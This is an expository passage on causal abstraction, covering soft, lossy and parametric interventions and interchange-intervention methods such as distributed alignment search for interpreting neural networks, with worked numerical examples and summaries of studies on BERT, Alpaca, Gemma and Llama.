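The rule that defines ω_τ identifies a high-level intervention by the set of states it leaves possible. This works for hard interventions because the values they fix fully describe them.

The natural extension to soft interventions is the set of states in which the changed variables take values that the new equations can produce. But different equations can produce the same values, so this set no longer identifies the intervention. Agreement in every context does not always identify it either.

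Massidda and colleagues show this with a second parity example, in which the first two integers are never both odd. A low-level intervention replaces the third number by the sum of the first two. A sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd, so the high-level equation could be "the first two parities are equal". It could also be "both numbers are even", because the two equations disagree only when both numbers are odd, which no context produces. Massidda and colleagues prove that ω is ambiguous whenever the high-level allowed set contains two such interventions on a variable that have the same range and give the same results in every context.

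They keep the condition on sets of states and the requirement that ω be surjective, but they strengthen the agreement condition. Write F^i(x, e) for the result of applying every low-level equation once, after intervention i, to a state x in context e, and G for the same operation at the high level. They require

τ(F^i(x, e)) = G^ω(i)(τ(x), τ_U(e))

for every context e and every state x, including states that the model never reaches. Starting from two odd numbers now rules out "both numbers are even", because their sum is even and this equation gives false. Under the stronger condition ω is unique, sends ∅ to ∅ and preserves an order on soft interventions that extends the usual one.

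When all the allowed interventions are hard, the definition given by Massidda and colleagues implies τ-abstraction, but the converse fails, although they state that the two are equivalent. Suppose the second bulb is wired to copy the first, so B₁ = E₁, B₂ = B₁ and N = 2E₁. For interventions that set both bulbs or neither, the model of N and L is still a τ-abstraction. But if E₁ = 1 and both bulbs start off, applying each low-level equation once turns on only bulb 1, which gives N = 1, while the high-level equation gives N = 2. The stronger condition can therefore reject a sound model if variables in the same group affect one another.

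### The explicit form of the map

In the constructive case, each high-level variable Y summarises its own group of low-level variables, Π(Y), through its own part of the state map, τ_Y. Massidda and colleagues prove that the counterpart of a low-level intervention i can then only replace the equations of variables whose groups i touches, and that the new equation for such a variable must be

g_Y(y, u) = τ_Y(F^i_Π(Y)(τ⁻¹(y), τ_U⁻¹(u))).

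To compute it, take a high-level state y and context u, and choose any low-level state and context that map to them. Apply the equations for the group Π(Y) as they stand after the intervention, and summarise the result with τ_Y. If the model is a soft abstraction, the choice makes no difference. (The proof does not in fact need the groups to be separate.)

Their example is a circuit that adds two bits, X₁ and X₂. It stores the carry in X₃ = AND(X₁, X₂) and the last digit in X₄, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The high-level model has Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂, and τ computes Y₃ as 2X₃ + X₄. Forcing the last digit to 1 is a hard intervention, do(X₄=1), but it leaves the carry free:

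| Y₁, Y₂ | X₃, X₄ after do(X₄=1) | Y₃ after do(X₄=1) | Y₃ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

The counterpart is the soft intervention that replaces Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂ with Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1. If only hard interventions were allowed, ω_τ would be undefined, because Y₃ can be 1 or 3.

The formula is a necessary condition, so we can also use it to rule out soft abstractions. Suppose the high-level context records only how many of the bulbs' coins came up 1. After an intervention removes bulb 1, the formula gives N = 0 or N = 1 depending on which low-level context one picks, so no soft abstraction with those contexts can cover that intervention.

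### Lossy representations

All the exact relations so far require low-level interventions with the same high-level counterpart to have the same high-level effect. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) drop this requirement in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. They call a version of it the *abstract invariance condition*, which lets τ merge two low-level values only if they have the same effects on the other high-level variables in every context. They argue that compressed representations of data usually violate this condition, or that nobody can check whether they do.

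Their example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. The high-level model merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap".

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company 1's customers | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of company 2's customers | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Setting the plan to "cheap" is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol. Xia and Bareinboim resolve the ambiguity by treating the high-level hard intervention as a low-level soft intervention that picks a cheap plan at random, giving each plan the probability it already has among that company's cheap plans. For company 1, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of plan 1, so the chance of a successful claim is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. For company 2, the odds are reversed, so the chance is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.26.

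They prove that, under this reading, one can always construct a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on both interventions and counterfactual questions. The construction moves the lost detail (which cheap plan it was) into the exogenous variables. It assumes that the model has no loops and finitely many values, and that the state map has separate groups.

The causal graph may have to change too. In the low-level model, the company affects claims only through the plan, so it makes no difference once somebody fixes the plan. If somebody fixes the plan only as "cheap", the company still matters, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The high-level graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the high-level model recorded only whether an image was light or dark.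 A model trained with the original graph could not learn the correct effect, but when they added the extra arrow, the error fell as the number of samples grew.

The model makes the strong assumption that whoever imposes "cheap" distributes customers over the cheap plans in each company's existing proportions. If a regulator bans expensive plans and company 1 moves everyone to plan 2, the chance of a successful claim is 0.1, not the model's 0.74. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses weights over low-level interventions to determine how much an error counts, whereas here the weights define the high-level intervention. The model therefore has no error for the assumed mixture, though it is off by 0.16 for plan 1 and by 0.64 for plan 2.

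### Parametric interventions

Saulus and colleagues keep hard interventions at the low level but relax the high-level side of the definition. They want to learn the high-level model from low-level data instead of having an expert propose one, so they cannot know in advance which groups of variables to set together.

They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden *factors*, each a function of some low-level variables. The factors become the high-level variables, and τ computes them. Substituting the low-level equations into the factors' equations gives a high-level model with the same contexts as the low-level model.

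A hard intervention on a low-level variable then changes one ingredient of every factor that uses it. Suppose factor Z₃ depends on X₄ and X₆, which in turn depend on Z₁ and Z₂. Its high-level equation is

Z₃ = F(f₄(Z₁), f₆(Z₂)),

and do(X₄=c) turns it into Z₃ = F(c, f₆(Z₂)). Saulus and colleagues describe this as a *parametric intervention*, meaning one that builds the new equation out of the old one. "Double whatever the equation gives" is a simple example. A soft intervention is the special case that ignores the old equation. Once all the equations are known, one could also write the new equation for Z₃ as an ordinary soft intervention, since it uses no new inputs.

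They prove that the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one for any set of low-level hard interventions, as long as the high-level allowed set contains exactly their counterparts, so no intervention has to be left out for lack of one. In the example of the falling object, the model of kinetic energy K and potential energy P failed under do(M=2) because the intervention's only counterpart was ∅. If the high-level model keeps the exogenous variables for mass, speed (U_V) and height (U_H), do(M=2) has a counterpart that replaces the two energy equations with K = U_V² and P = 19.62·U_H.

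The drawback is a less independent high-level model. It retains every low-level context, and translating an intervention on X₄ requires the inner function f₄, or at least knowledge of where it enters. Someone with only the collapsed equation for Z₃ may not be able to work out how do(X₄=c) changes that equation.

In practice the factors and equations are learned from data. The learning objective averages over the training interventions, weighting each by how often it occurs. Saulus and colleagues prove a bound on the abstraction error that shrinks linearly as this objective improves, if the learned functions never magnify a change in their inputs by more than a fixed factor. Because the bound is on an average, errors can still be large on interventions that are rare in the data, as in the greenhouse.

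## Interchange interventions in neural networks

A trained neural network is a convenient low-level model. Its weights fix every equation exactly, so researchers don't have to estimate the equations from data. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can also measure and set every internal value with perfect precision, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. But a list of millions of known equations doesn't explain much. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their answers, therefore propose a simple algorithm and test whether it is an abstraction of the network.

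### The network and the algorithm as causal models

A network computes its output from its input in layers. Each number in the layers between input and output (a *hidden value*) is an endogenous variable, and its structural equation is the formula that computes it from the previous layer. The input can serve as the context, but Geiger and colleagues treat it as a group of variables, so running the network on an input is an intervention.

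The proposed algorithm is the high-level model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that adds three digits a, b and c. One algorithm for this adds the first two digits and then the third:

S = a + b, O = S + c.

A network that adds b and c first would give the same outputs, and so would one that adds all three at once. To tell these networks apart, we have to intervene on their hidden values, which requires a claim about where the network stores S. We state this claim as an *alignment map*, which assigns each high-level variable its own part of the network's internal state, such as a group of neurons.

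### Swapping values between two runs

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Suppose the alignment map assigns S to a location L in the network.

1. Run the network on the source and record the value at L.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the value at L with the recorded one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and read the output.

This is a hard intervention on L, with a value from another run. We then do the same in the algorithm. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,6), the source gives S = 9, and setting S to 9 in the base run gives O = 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it passes this test.

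One pair of inputs isn't enough to show that the location carries a + b. If it carried b + c, it would hold 11 on the source, and the network would also output 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4,5,7) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the network would output 12 if the location carried a + b and 13 if it carried b + c.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Write N(b, s) for the network's output on base b with L at its value from source s, and A(b, s) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap of S. For n inputs,

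IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not. For three digits there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. If k variables each take their value from a different source, the average runs over n^(k+1) combinations.

IIA is a special case of the averaged measures in the previous section. The distance is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't, every pair has the same weight, and IIA is 1 minus the abstraction error. IIA compares only outputs, so the hidden values after L can differ in any way that doesn't change the output. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

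### A network with two hidden values

Suppose a network for the addition task has two hidden values that are always equal,

h₁ = h₂ = a + b,

and computes its output as h₁ + c + 10·|h₁ − h₂|. On any input the last term is 0, so the network adds correctly. The table shows what happens on the base (1,2,3) when somebody changes the hidden values.

| Intervention | (h₁, h₂) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
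| none | (3, 3) | 6 |
| take both from (4,5,6) | (9, 9) | 12 |
| take only h₁ from (4,5,6) | (9, 3) | 72 |
| take only h₂ from (4,5,6) | (3, 9) | 66 |
| set them by hand | (9, 0) | 102 |

If the alignment map assigns S to both hidden values together, every swap leaves them equal and the network agrees with the algorithm on all million pairs, so IIA is 100%. If the map assigns S to h₁ alone, the network and the algorithm agree only when the base and the source have the same sum a + b, so IIA is 6.7%.

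No input produces the pair (9,0). The algorithm can't predict the resulting 102, because S is the sum of two digits. S is therefore at most 18, and O is at most 21 when c is 3. So the algorithm is exact for interchange interventions on the pair but not for arbitrary hard interventions on it.

This failure depends on the range of S. If S could be any number, we could use the state map h₁ + 10·|h₁ − h₂|, which sends (9,0) to S = 99, and the algorithm would correctly predict 99 + 3 = 102. The algorithm would be exact for every way of setting both hidden values, but S would take values that no two digits add up to.

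### What the inputs leave out

The 1,000 inputs produce only 19 different pairs of hidden values, from (0,0) to (18,18), so interchange interventions on the whole pair can set it only to one of these 19. In general, an interchange intervention sets a location only to values that some input produces there.

Geiger and colleagues build this restriction into the state map. They choose the locations, then use the inputs to work out what each hidden value means. For example, the input (4,5,6) produces (9,9) in the network and S = 9 in the algorithm, so (9,9) means S = 9. The state map is undefined for any pair that no input produces.

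This method fails, for example, when a location holds only a. The inputs (1,2,3) and (1,5,3) then both produce the value 1 there, but S is 3 for the first and 6 for the second. No state map can translate the value 1 into both 3 and 6, so S does not abstract that location.

Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction requires the state map to be defined for every low-level state, but Geiger and colleagues' definition doesn't. So as long as S stays between 0 and 18, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network with two hidden values under Geiger and colleagues' definition but not under Beckers and Halpern's. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* avoids the ambiguity by treating *interchange abstraction* as a separate notion, which amounts to constructive abstraction with agreement required only for hidden states that inputs produce.

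When the state map is partly undefined, the rule that derives the intervention map no longer determines which interventions are allowed. The state map is defined for only one pair with h₁ = 9, which is (9,9). If we ignore the other pairs, do(h₁=9) corresponds to do(S=9), which predicts 12 where the network gives 72. In a footnote, Geiger and colleagues adopt a stricter convention, under which an intervention has no counterpart if the state map is undefined for even one state consistent with it. Taken literally, this excludes even an ordinary run of the network, because under the rule, fixing only the input does not restrict the hidden values.

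The worked example lists the allowed interventions explicitly. In its task, *hierarchical equality*, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first computes whether each pair matches (Y₁ and Y₂) and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The allowed set contains the 81 ordinary runs, runs on a base input with Y₁ or Y₂ replaced by its value from one source input (81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source), and runs with both replaced by values from two different sources (81³ = 531,441 combinations).

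Swaps from different sources can create states that no input produces, even though each part comes from a real run. Suppose an algorithm for addition kept two copies of the sum, and the alignment map assigned one to h₁ and the other to h₂. Taking h₁ from (4,5,6) and h₂ from (0,0,0) would give the pair (9,0). A swap from a single source can also create such a state, because everything outside the swapped location keeps its base value, as with (9,3) in the table. Geiger and colleagues also define *recursive* interchange interventions, which take their values from a run that already includes a swap, so even an individual value may be one that no ordinary run produces.

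### The first studies on a language model

Geiger, Richardson and Potts used interchange interventions on a language model in 2020. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues connected the method to causal abstraction and tested it on the language model BERT. BERT has 12 layers, and each layer represents every word of a text as a vector of numbers.

The task was to decide how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The researchers trained two networks on 500,000 such pairs. BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, while an older kind of network, a BiLSTM, got 46.3%.

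The dataset comes with an algorithm that solves it by matching up the phrases of the two sentences, working out how each pair of phrases is related, and combining the results step by step until it reaches the whole sentence. For each intermediate result, the researchers used a version of the algorithm that kept only that result as a hidden variable, and looked for a vector in the network that carried it. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and, for each of the million ordered pairs, replaced the vector in one example with the vector from the other. In BERT they did this for 14 intermediate results in 11 layers.

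They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap agreed with the algorithm, in both directions, rather than reporting an average. On such a set, the algorithm is an exact abstraction. For almost all the intermediate results, the set contained a significant share of the examples for BERT but was much smaller for the BiLSTM. For the relation between the two object phrases ("bread" and "bread" in the example), the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, above the position of the first sentence's object adjective.

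An exact abstraction is a limited result if the set of inputs was chosen after testing, because removing inputs also removes interventions, and an abstraction can easily hold on a small enough set. If two phrases are related in the same way in every example of a set, swapping that relation between examples should change nothing, so even a location with no effect on the network's output would pass. The researchers therefore required at least one swap in the set to change the algorithm's answer, which is still a weak requirement.

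They also compared interchange interventions with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a quantity off hidden values. Probes found the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. A small network in their appendix shows how this can happen. Its three hidden values are a + b, a + b + c and c, but its output uses only the second. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first hidden value, but swapping that value never changes the output.

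*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) then trained networks on interchange interventions. The hypothesis was that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it learned to represent these relations fully.

### Operations that edit an equation

The BERT study swapped whole vectors, which is too coarse if one vector carries several high-level variables. Swapping single neurons doesn't help if each variable is spread over many neurons.

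Geiger and colleagues deal with this by allowing *interventionals*, operations that turn the old equations of some variables into new ones. Like the parametric interventions of the previous section, they can build on the old equation instead of discarding it. One example is "compute the number as before, then change its tens digit to 9". If the old equation gives 347, the new one gives 397.

The model has a variable only for the whole number, but operations that set single digits combine in the same way as hard interventions on separate variables, so one can treat the tens digit as a variable too. Geiger and colleagues call a collection of operations that combine like hard interventions an *intervention algebra*. The interventional "compute the truth value as before, then negate it" does not qualify, because applying it twice restores the original equation, whereas applying a hard intervention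 twice has the same effect as applying it once.

Exact transformation can be defined so that the function ω can map one intervention algebra to another. Directions in the space of hidden values can then serve as variables, just as neurons can.

They give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network computes whether both are 1, but it stores them in coordinates that are tilted by 20°:

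y₁ = 0.94·x₁ + 0.34·x₂, y₂ = −0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂.

The output undoes the tilt and checks whether x₁ + x₂ = 2.

Suppose we replace x₁ in the base input (0,1) with its value from the source input (1,0). The algorithm then has two 1s and outputs "true". If we swap y₁ in the network, the hidden values become (0.94, 0.94), the output layer computes a sum of 1.77 instead of 2, and the network outputs "false". The network outputs "true" if we use a *distributed* interchange intervention, in which we first rotate the hidden values back by 20°, then swap the first coordinate and restore the rotation.

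Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the swap in rotated coordinates has an IIA of 100%. Swapping y₁ has an IIA of 13/16, or 81%, although y₁ is the wrong variable. The algorithm outputs "false" in 12 of the 16 cases, so IIA scores need to be compared with a baseline such as the 75% that a network would score by always outputting "false".

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it. Let h(b) and h(s) be the hidden vectors on the base and the source, R a rotation matrix, and M a list of 0s and 1s that marks the coordinates to swap. The intervention replaces h(b) with

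R⁻¹[(1 − M)·R h(b) + M·R h(s)],

where the products with M and 1 − M go coordinate by coordinate. The network then computes its output from this new vector. DAS adjusts R, by gradient descent, to bring the network's outputs closer to those that the algorithm gives after the same swap. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.

Each rotation R defines its own set of allowed interventions. If R is the identity, these interventions swap the values of neurons. For other rotations, they swap values along one or more directions that may involve every neuron in the layer, and most of these swaps are not interchange interventions on any group of neurons. DAS therefore searches many sets of allowed interventions for one in which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers dispute how much a high IIA proves after such a search.

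In the network with two hidden values, DAS could find a smaller location for S than the pair, namely the average of h₁ and h₂. Swapping only the average and keeping the difference between h₁ and h₂ gives (9,9) again, because the difference is 0 on every input. An input can produce this vector, but in larger networks the swap may create a vector that no input produces, since it combines one part of the source vector with another part of the base vector.

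Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network trained on hierarchical equality. They could not tell from the weights whether the network used the algorithm with Y₁ and Y₂, but they report that after a learned rotation of the network's hidden values, the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network.

### Four algorithms for a language model

In DAS, the researcher must choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number during training. Each entry of M starts between 0 and 1, so a coordinate can be partly swapped. Training moves the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates while pushing the entries towards 0 or 1.

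"Interpretability at Scale: Identifying Causal Mechanisms in Alpaca" applies a version of distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The task was to say "yes" if a price lies between two amounts given in the instruction and "no" otherwise, and Alpaca got 85% of the answers right. The paper proposes four algorithms that Alpaca might be using. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's correct answers alone are not evidence for one over another. The search learns a rotation of the model's internal representation, a matrix with 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million parameters. A separate rotation was trained at each of many word positions in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers.

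| Hidden variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. The scores for the other two look less respectable when compared with those for the random rotations. The middle column gives the best scores across all positions and layers and three training runs, so a location chosen in advance would probably score lower.

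The rotation also worked on new inputs. Its IIA was 0.94 with the limits used in training, $5.49 and $8.49, and 0.95 with limits not used in training, $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". Each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden vector's dimensions.

As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the method on a network of the same size with random weights. The IIA reached up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the more common answer, and fell to 0 on all the tests with new inputs. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the scores on the original task, because they add interventions that the search was not fitted to.

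### Finding where an algorithm fits

An IIA between chance and 100% can arise because the network deviates from the algorithm at random, or because it follows the algorithm on some inputs and not on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to the idea of the BERT study and look for groups of inputs within which swaps succeed.

In one test, they trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. The model was right 99.7% of the time, and they excluded the inputs it got wrong. They then deliberately proposed an algorithm that was too simple, whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a location halfway through the network where swapping this variable had an IIA of about 0.78.

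They drew a graph with one point for each input and a line between two inputs if swaps in both directions agreed with the algorithm. They then searched this graph for a large group with at least 98% of the possible lines, because requiring every line would let a few failed swaps break up an otherwise coherent group. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o₁ AND o₂" was true or false. When it was false, the answer was o₃.

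This is what one would expect if the location carried o₃ and not the final answer. Such a location would give these rates of agreement:

| | Source with "o₁ AND o₂" false | Source with "o₁ AND o₂" true |
|---|---|---|
| Base with "o₁ AND o₂" false | 100% | 50% |
| Base with "o₁ AND o₂" true | 50% | 100% |

"o₁ AND o₂" is false for three quarters of the inputs, so the base and the source come from the same group in 10 of 16 cases. The average accuracy is 10/16 + (6/16)·½ = 13/16, or 81%, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. The one-variable algorithm is exact if the allowed set contains only swaps within a group, but it is right only half the time for swaps between groups.

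Li and colleagues used the boundary between the groups to identify the variable missing from the algorithm, "o₁ AND o₂". They added it as a hidden variable, and DAS found a location for it with nearly perfect IIA. At an earlier location with a middling score, the same analysis separated the inputs by o₁. To check that the original two groups were not an accident of the sampled inputs, they trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belonged to. One classifier used the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, another used only features of the network's hidden values, and their predictions largely agreed.

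## What happens when a network is tested with more interventions

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95% is an average over one set of swaps. Testing the same alignment map with swaps on more pairs of inputs, or with internal values that no input produces, can expose failures that the original test missed.

A researcher can also search a larger family of alignment maps. This needs no new inputs, but each map has its own set of allowed interventions, so a larger family gives the search more ways to reach a high score.

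### Which inputs an algorithm fits

Li and colleagues' grouping method found two kinds of input in the logic task. They also applied it to language models they had not trained. In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question about one of them, such as who filled a cup. The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which is the list position of the statement the question is about. The model answers more than 98% of the questions correctly.

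Li and colleagues swapped the whole layer-15 hidden vector at the end of the question. The swap agreed with the algorithm in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs. Every other pair fails in at least one direction, so the overall IIA is at most 0.24 + 0.76/2 = 62%. The largest group of inputs that were nearly all interchangeable consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 by plotting accuracy against position, but the grouping method recovered it from the swaps alone.

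Keeping only questions about the first three statements and the last gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs. 81% of pairs agreed in both directions, as one would expect if failures in the two directions were independent (0.9² = 81%). A classifier that used features of the model's hidden values chose inputs with an IIA of 98%. The algorithm can therefore score well or poorly depending on how often the test asks about the middle of the list.

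The second task was to find a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone, using a benchmark of facts about cities. A version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained to do this had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. The grouping method then found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

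That 98% is weak evidence even for the narrower conclusion, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing. The BERT study had to guard against the same weakness. The Gemma result doesn't have this problem, because its group contains four different positions and most swaps between them should change the answer.

### What a sample of swaps guarantees

Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the reported score as an estimate of an average,

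θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where the input X comes from a stated distribution D, the intervention I comes from a stated distribution Π, and the score Y lies between 0 and 1. As before, IIA is 1 minus an average of this kind.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, the sample average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, this formula requires 18,445 tests. Someone who watches the results come in and stops when they look good needs a wider margin. For 5,000 tests, the margin is 1.9 points if the number was fixed in advance, and 4.6 points under a simple method that stays valid however often the researcher looks. Asiaee also describes a method that exploits low variation in the scores, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments.

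The guarantee covers only the stated distributions. One experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee built simpler versions with 256 units in that layer and compared them with the original under swaps. During a test, each unit of the simpler version took its value from another image with probability p, and Asiaee made the corresponding swap in the original network.

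| How the simpler version was made | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A test swaps about 26 units on average at p = 0.1, and 128 at p = 0.5. Both columns use the same networks and distribution of images. All three versions can be certified as at least 90% accurate at p = 0.1, but none can at p = 0.5.

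Researchers often look for failures by testing more interventions like those that have already failed. The plain average over these tests then no longer estimates the IIA under Π. Suppose that 10% of swaps fail under Π, and a tester draws 70% of the tests from Π and the other 30% from the failing swaps. Failures then make up 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 = 37% of the sample, so the plain average gives an IIA of 63% when the true value is 90%.

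Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each score by Π(I)/q(I), where q is the distribution the tester used. In the example, each failing swap is 3.7 times as common in the sample as under Π, so it gets weight 1/3.7, and the estimated failure rate is 0.37/3.7 = 10% again. The tester must choose q before seeing the next result. Drawing a fixed share of tests from Π prevents any weight from becoming very large.

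The correction removes the bias, but the search may still not save time. In one comparison, each method was run five times to establish that an IIA was below 0.70. Ordinary sampling took a median of 88 tests, while sampling guided by past failures took 118. To certify that a different IIA was at least 0.90, ordinary sampling took 1,217 tests and sampling guided by past failures took 3,800.

Searching many locations for the best score causes a similar bias. If a researcher computes a 95% interval at each of 100 locations, about five may miss the true value, and the highest score is especially likely to be too high. A simple correction is to use 99.95% intervals instead. No such correction can establish that IIA measures the right thing, and Asiaee says the method deals only with estimation.

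### A direction that works although the network never uses it

A swap along a direction in the hidden values can give the right answer through a route that the network never uses on its own. Take a network that reads a digit x and outputs the same digit. Its hidden values are

r = x, g = x, z = 0,

and its output is r + 2z. Later layers ignore g. They would respond to z, but z is 0 on every input, so the digit always reaches the output through r.

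Suppose a researcher looks only at g and z and proposes that some part of this location carries the digit to the output. The table shows swaps with base 2 and source 7, for which the proposed algorithm predicts an output of 7.

| What is swapped | (g, z) after the swap | Output | IIA over all 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (7, 0) | 2 | 10% |
| z | (2, 0) | 2 | 10% |
| both g and z | (7, 0) | 2 | 10% |
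| the diagonal direction | (4.5, 2.5) | 7 | 100% |

Swapping the diagonal direction replaces the part of the base vector along the diagonal with the source's and keeps the part at right angles to it. The diagonal part is (1, 1) for the base and (3.5, 3.5) for the source, so the swap gives (2, 0) − (1, 1) + (3.5, 3.5) = (4.5, 2.5). This sets z to half the difference between the two digits, and the output layer doubles it. DAS searches over rotations for the swap with the best outputs, so it can select this direction.

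Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2023). Their cases combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't vary across inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Liu and Chen write in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) that the reply disputed how often such cases arise in practice.

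### Hidden states that no input produces

The diagonal swap produced (4.5, 2.5), a pair of values that no digit produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate how swaps create such states using hidden vectors that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that if enough pairs are tested, swapping coordinates will produce a point outside the original shape unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

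The same effect appeared in language models with three common intervention methods, including the version of DAS used on Alpaca. Each method produced altered vectors that differed from the natural ones by more than natural vectors differ among themselves.

An intervention can be harmless even when it takes the network outside its natural states. If the next layer multiplies the hidden vector h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the later layers receive what they received before. Whether the change matters also depends on the claim being tested. The same v may change how much a single neuron contributes to Wh, so it could mislead someone studying that neuron.

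A swap can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a hidden vector feeds three units, and the network outputs "A" if the units' sum is positive. The intervention takes a vector from class B and adds the difference between the mean A vector and the mean B vector.

| Hidden vector | Values of the three units | Sum |
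|---|---|---|
| first natural A vector | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| second natural A vector | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| either natural B vector | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| first B vector after the intervention | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B vector after the intervention | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes both B answers to "A". For the first B vector, the change works through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues describe the whole effect as working through that unit, but the intervention gives the second B vector exactly the same unit values as a natural A vector.

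One suggested check on an intervention is to move the altered vector to the nearest point between natural A vectors. In this example, both altered vectors move to the midpoint between the two A vectors, where the sum is 0, so neither intervention still succeeds. The check therefore rejects even the success that used no hidden pathway. Also, a point between natural states need not be a natural state.

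Hidden pathways can stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", and a context value that favours it. After the intervention on the first B vector, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. On natural inputs, the network never answers "C" when the context value is below 1.25. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

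### Keeping swaps close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training the alignment map. If a swap should produce a state with S = 9 and c = 3, for example, they average the hidden vectors of natural inputs with those values and penalise the swapped vector for its distance from that average. In the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural vectors without lowering IIA.

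In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained one alignment map only to produce correct outputs and another only to keep the swapped vectors close to the averages. The second reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. This measures how far the swapped vectors would have to move to match the natural distribution. IIA was above 99% for both maps. Maps trained with a penalty for distance from the averages also worked better on classes they had not seen. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

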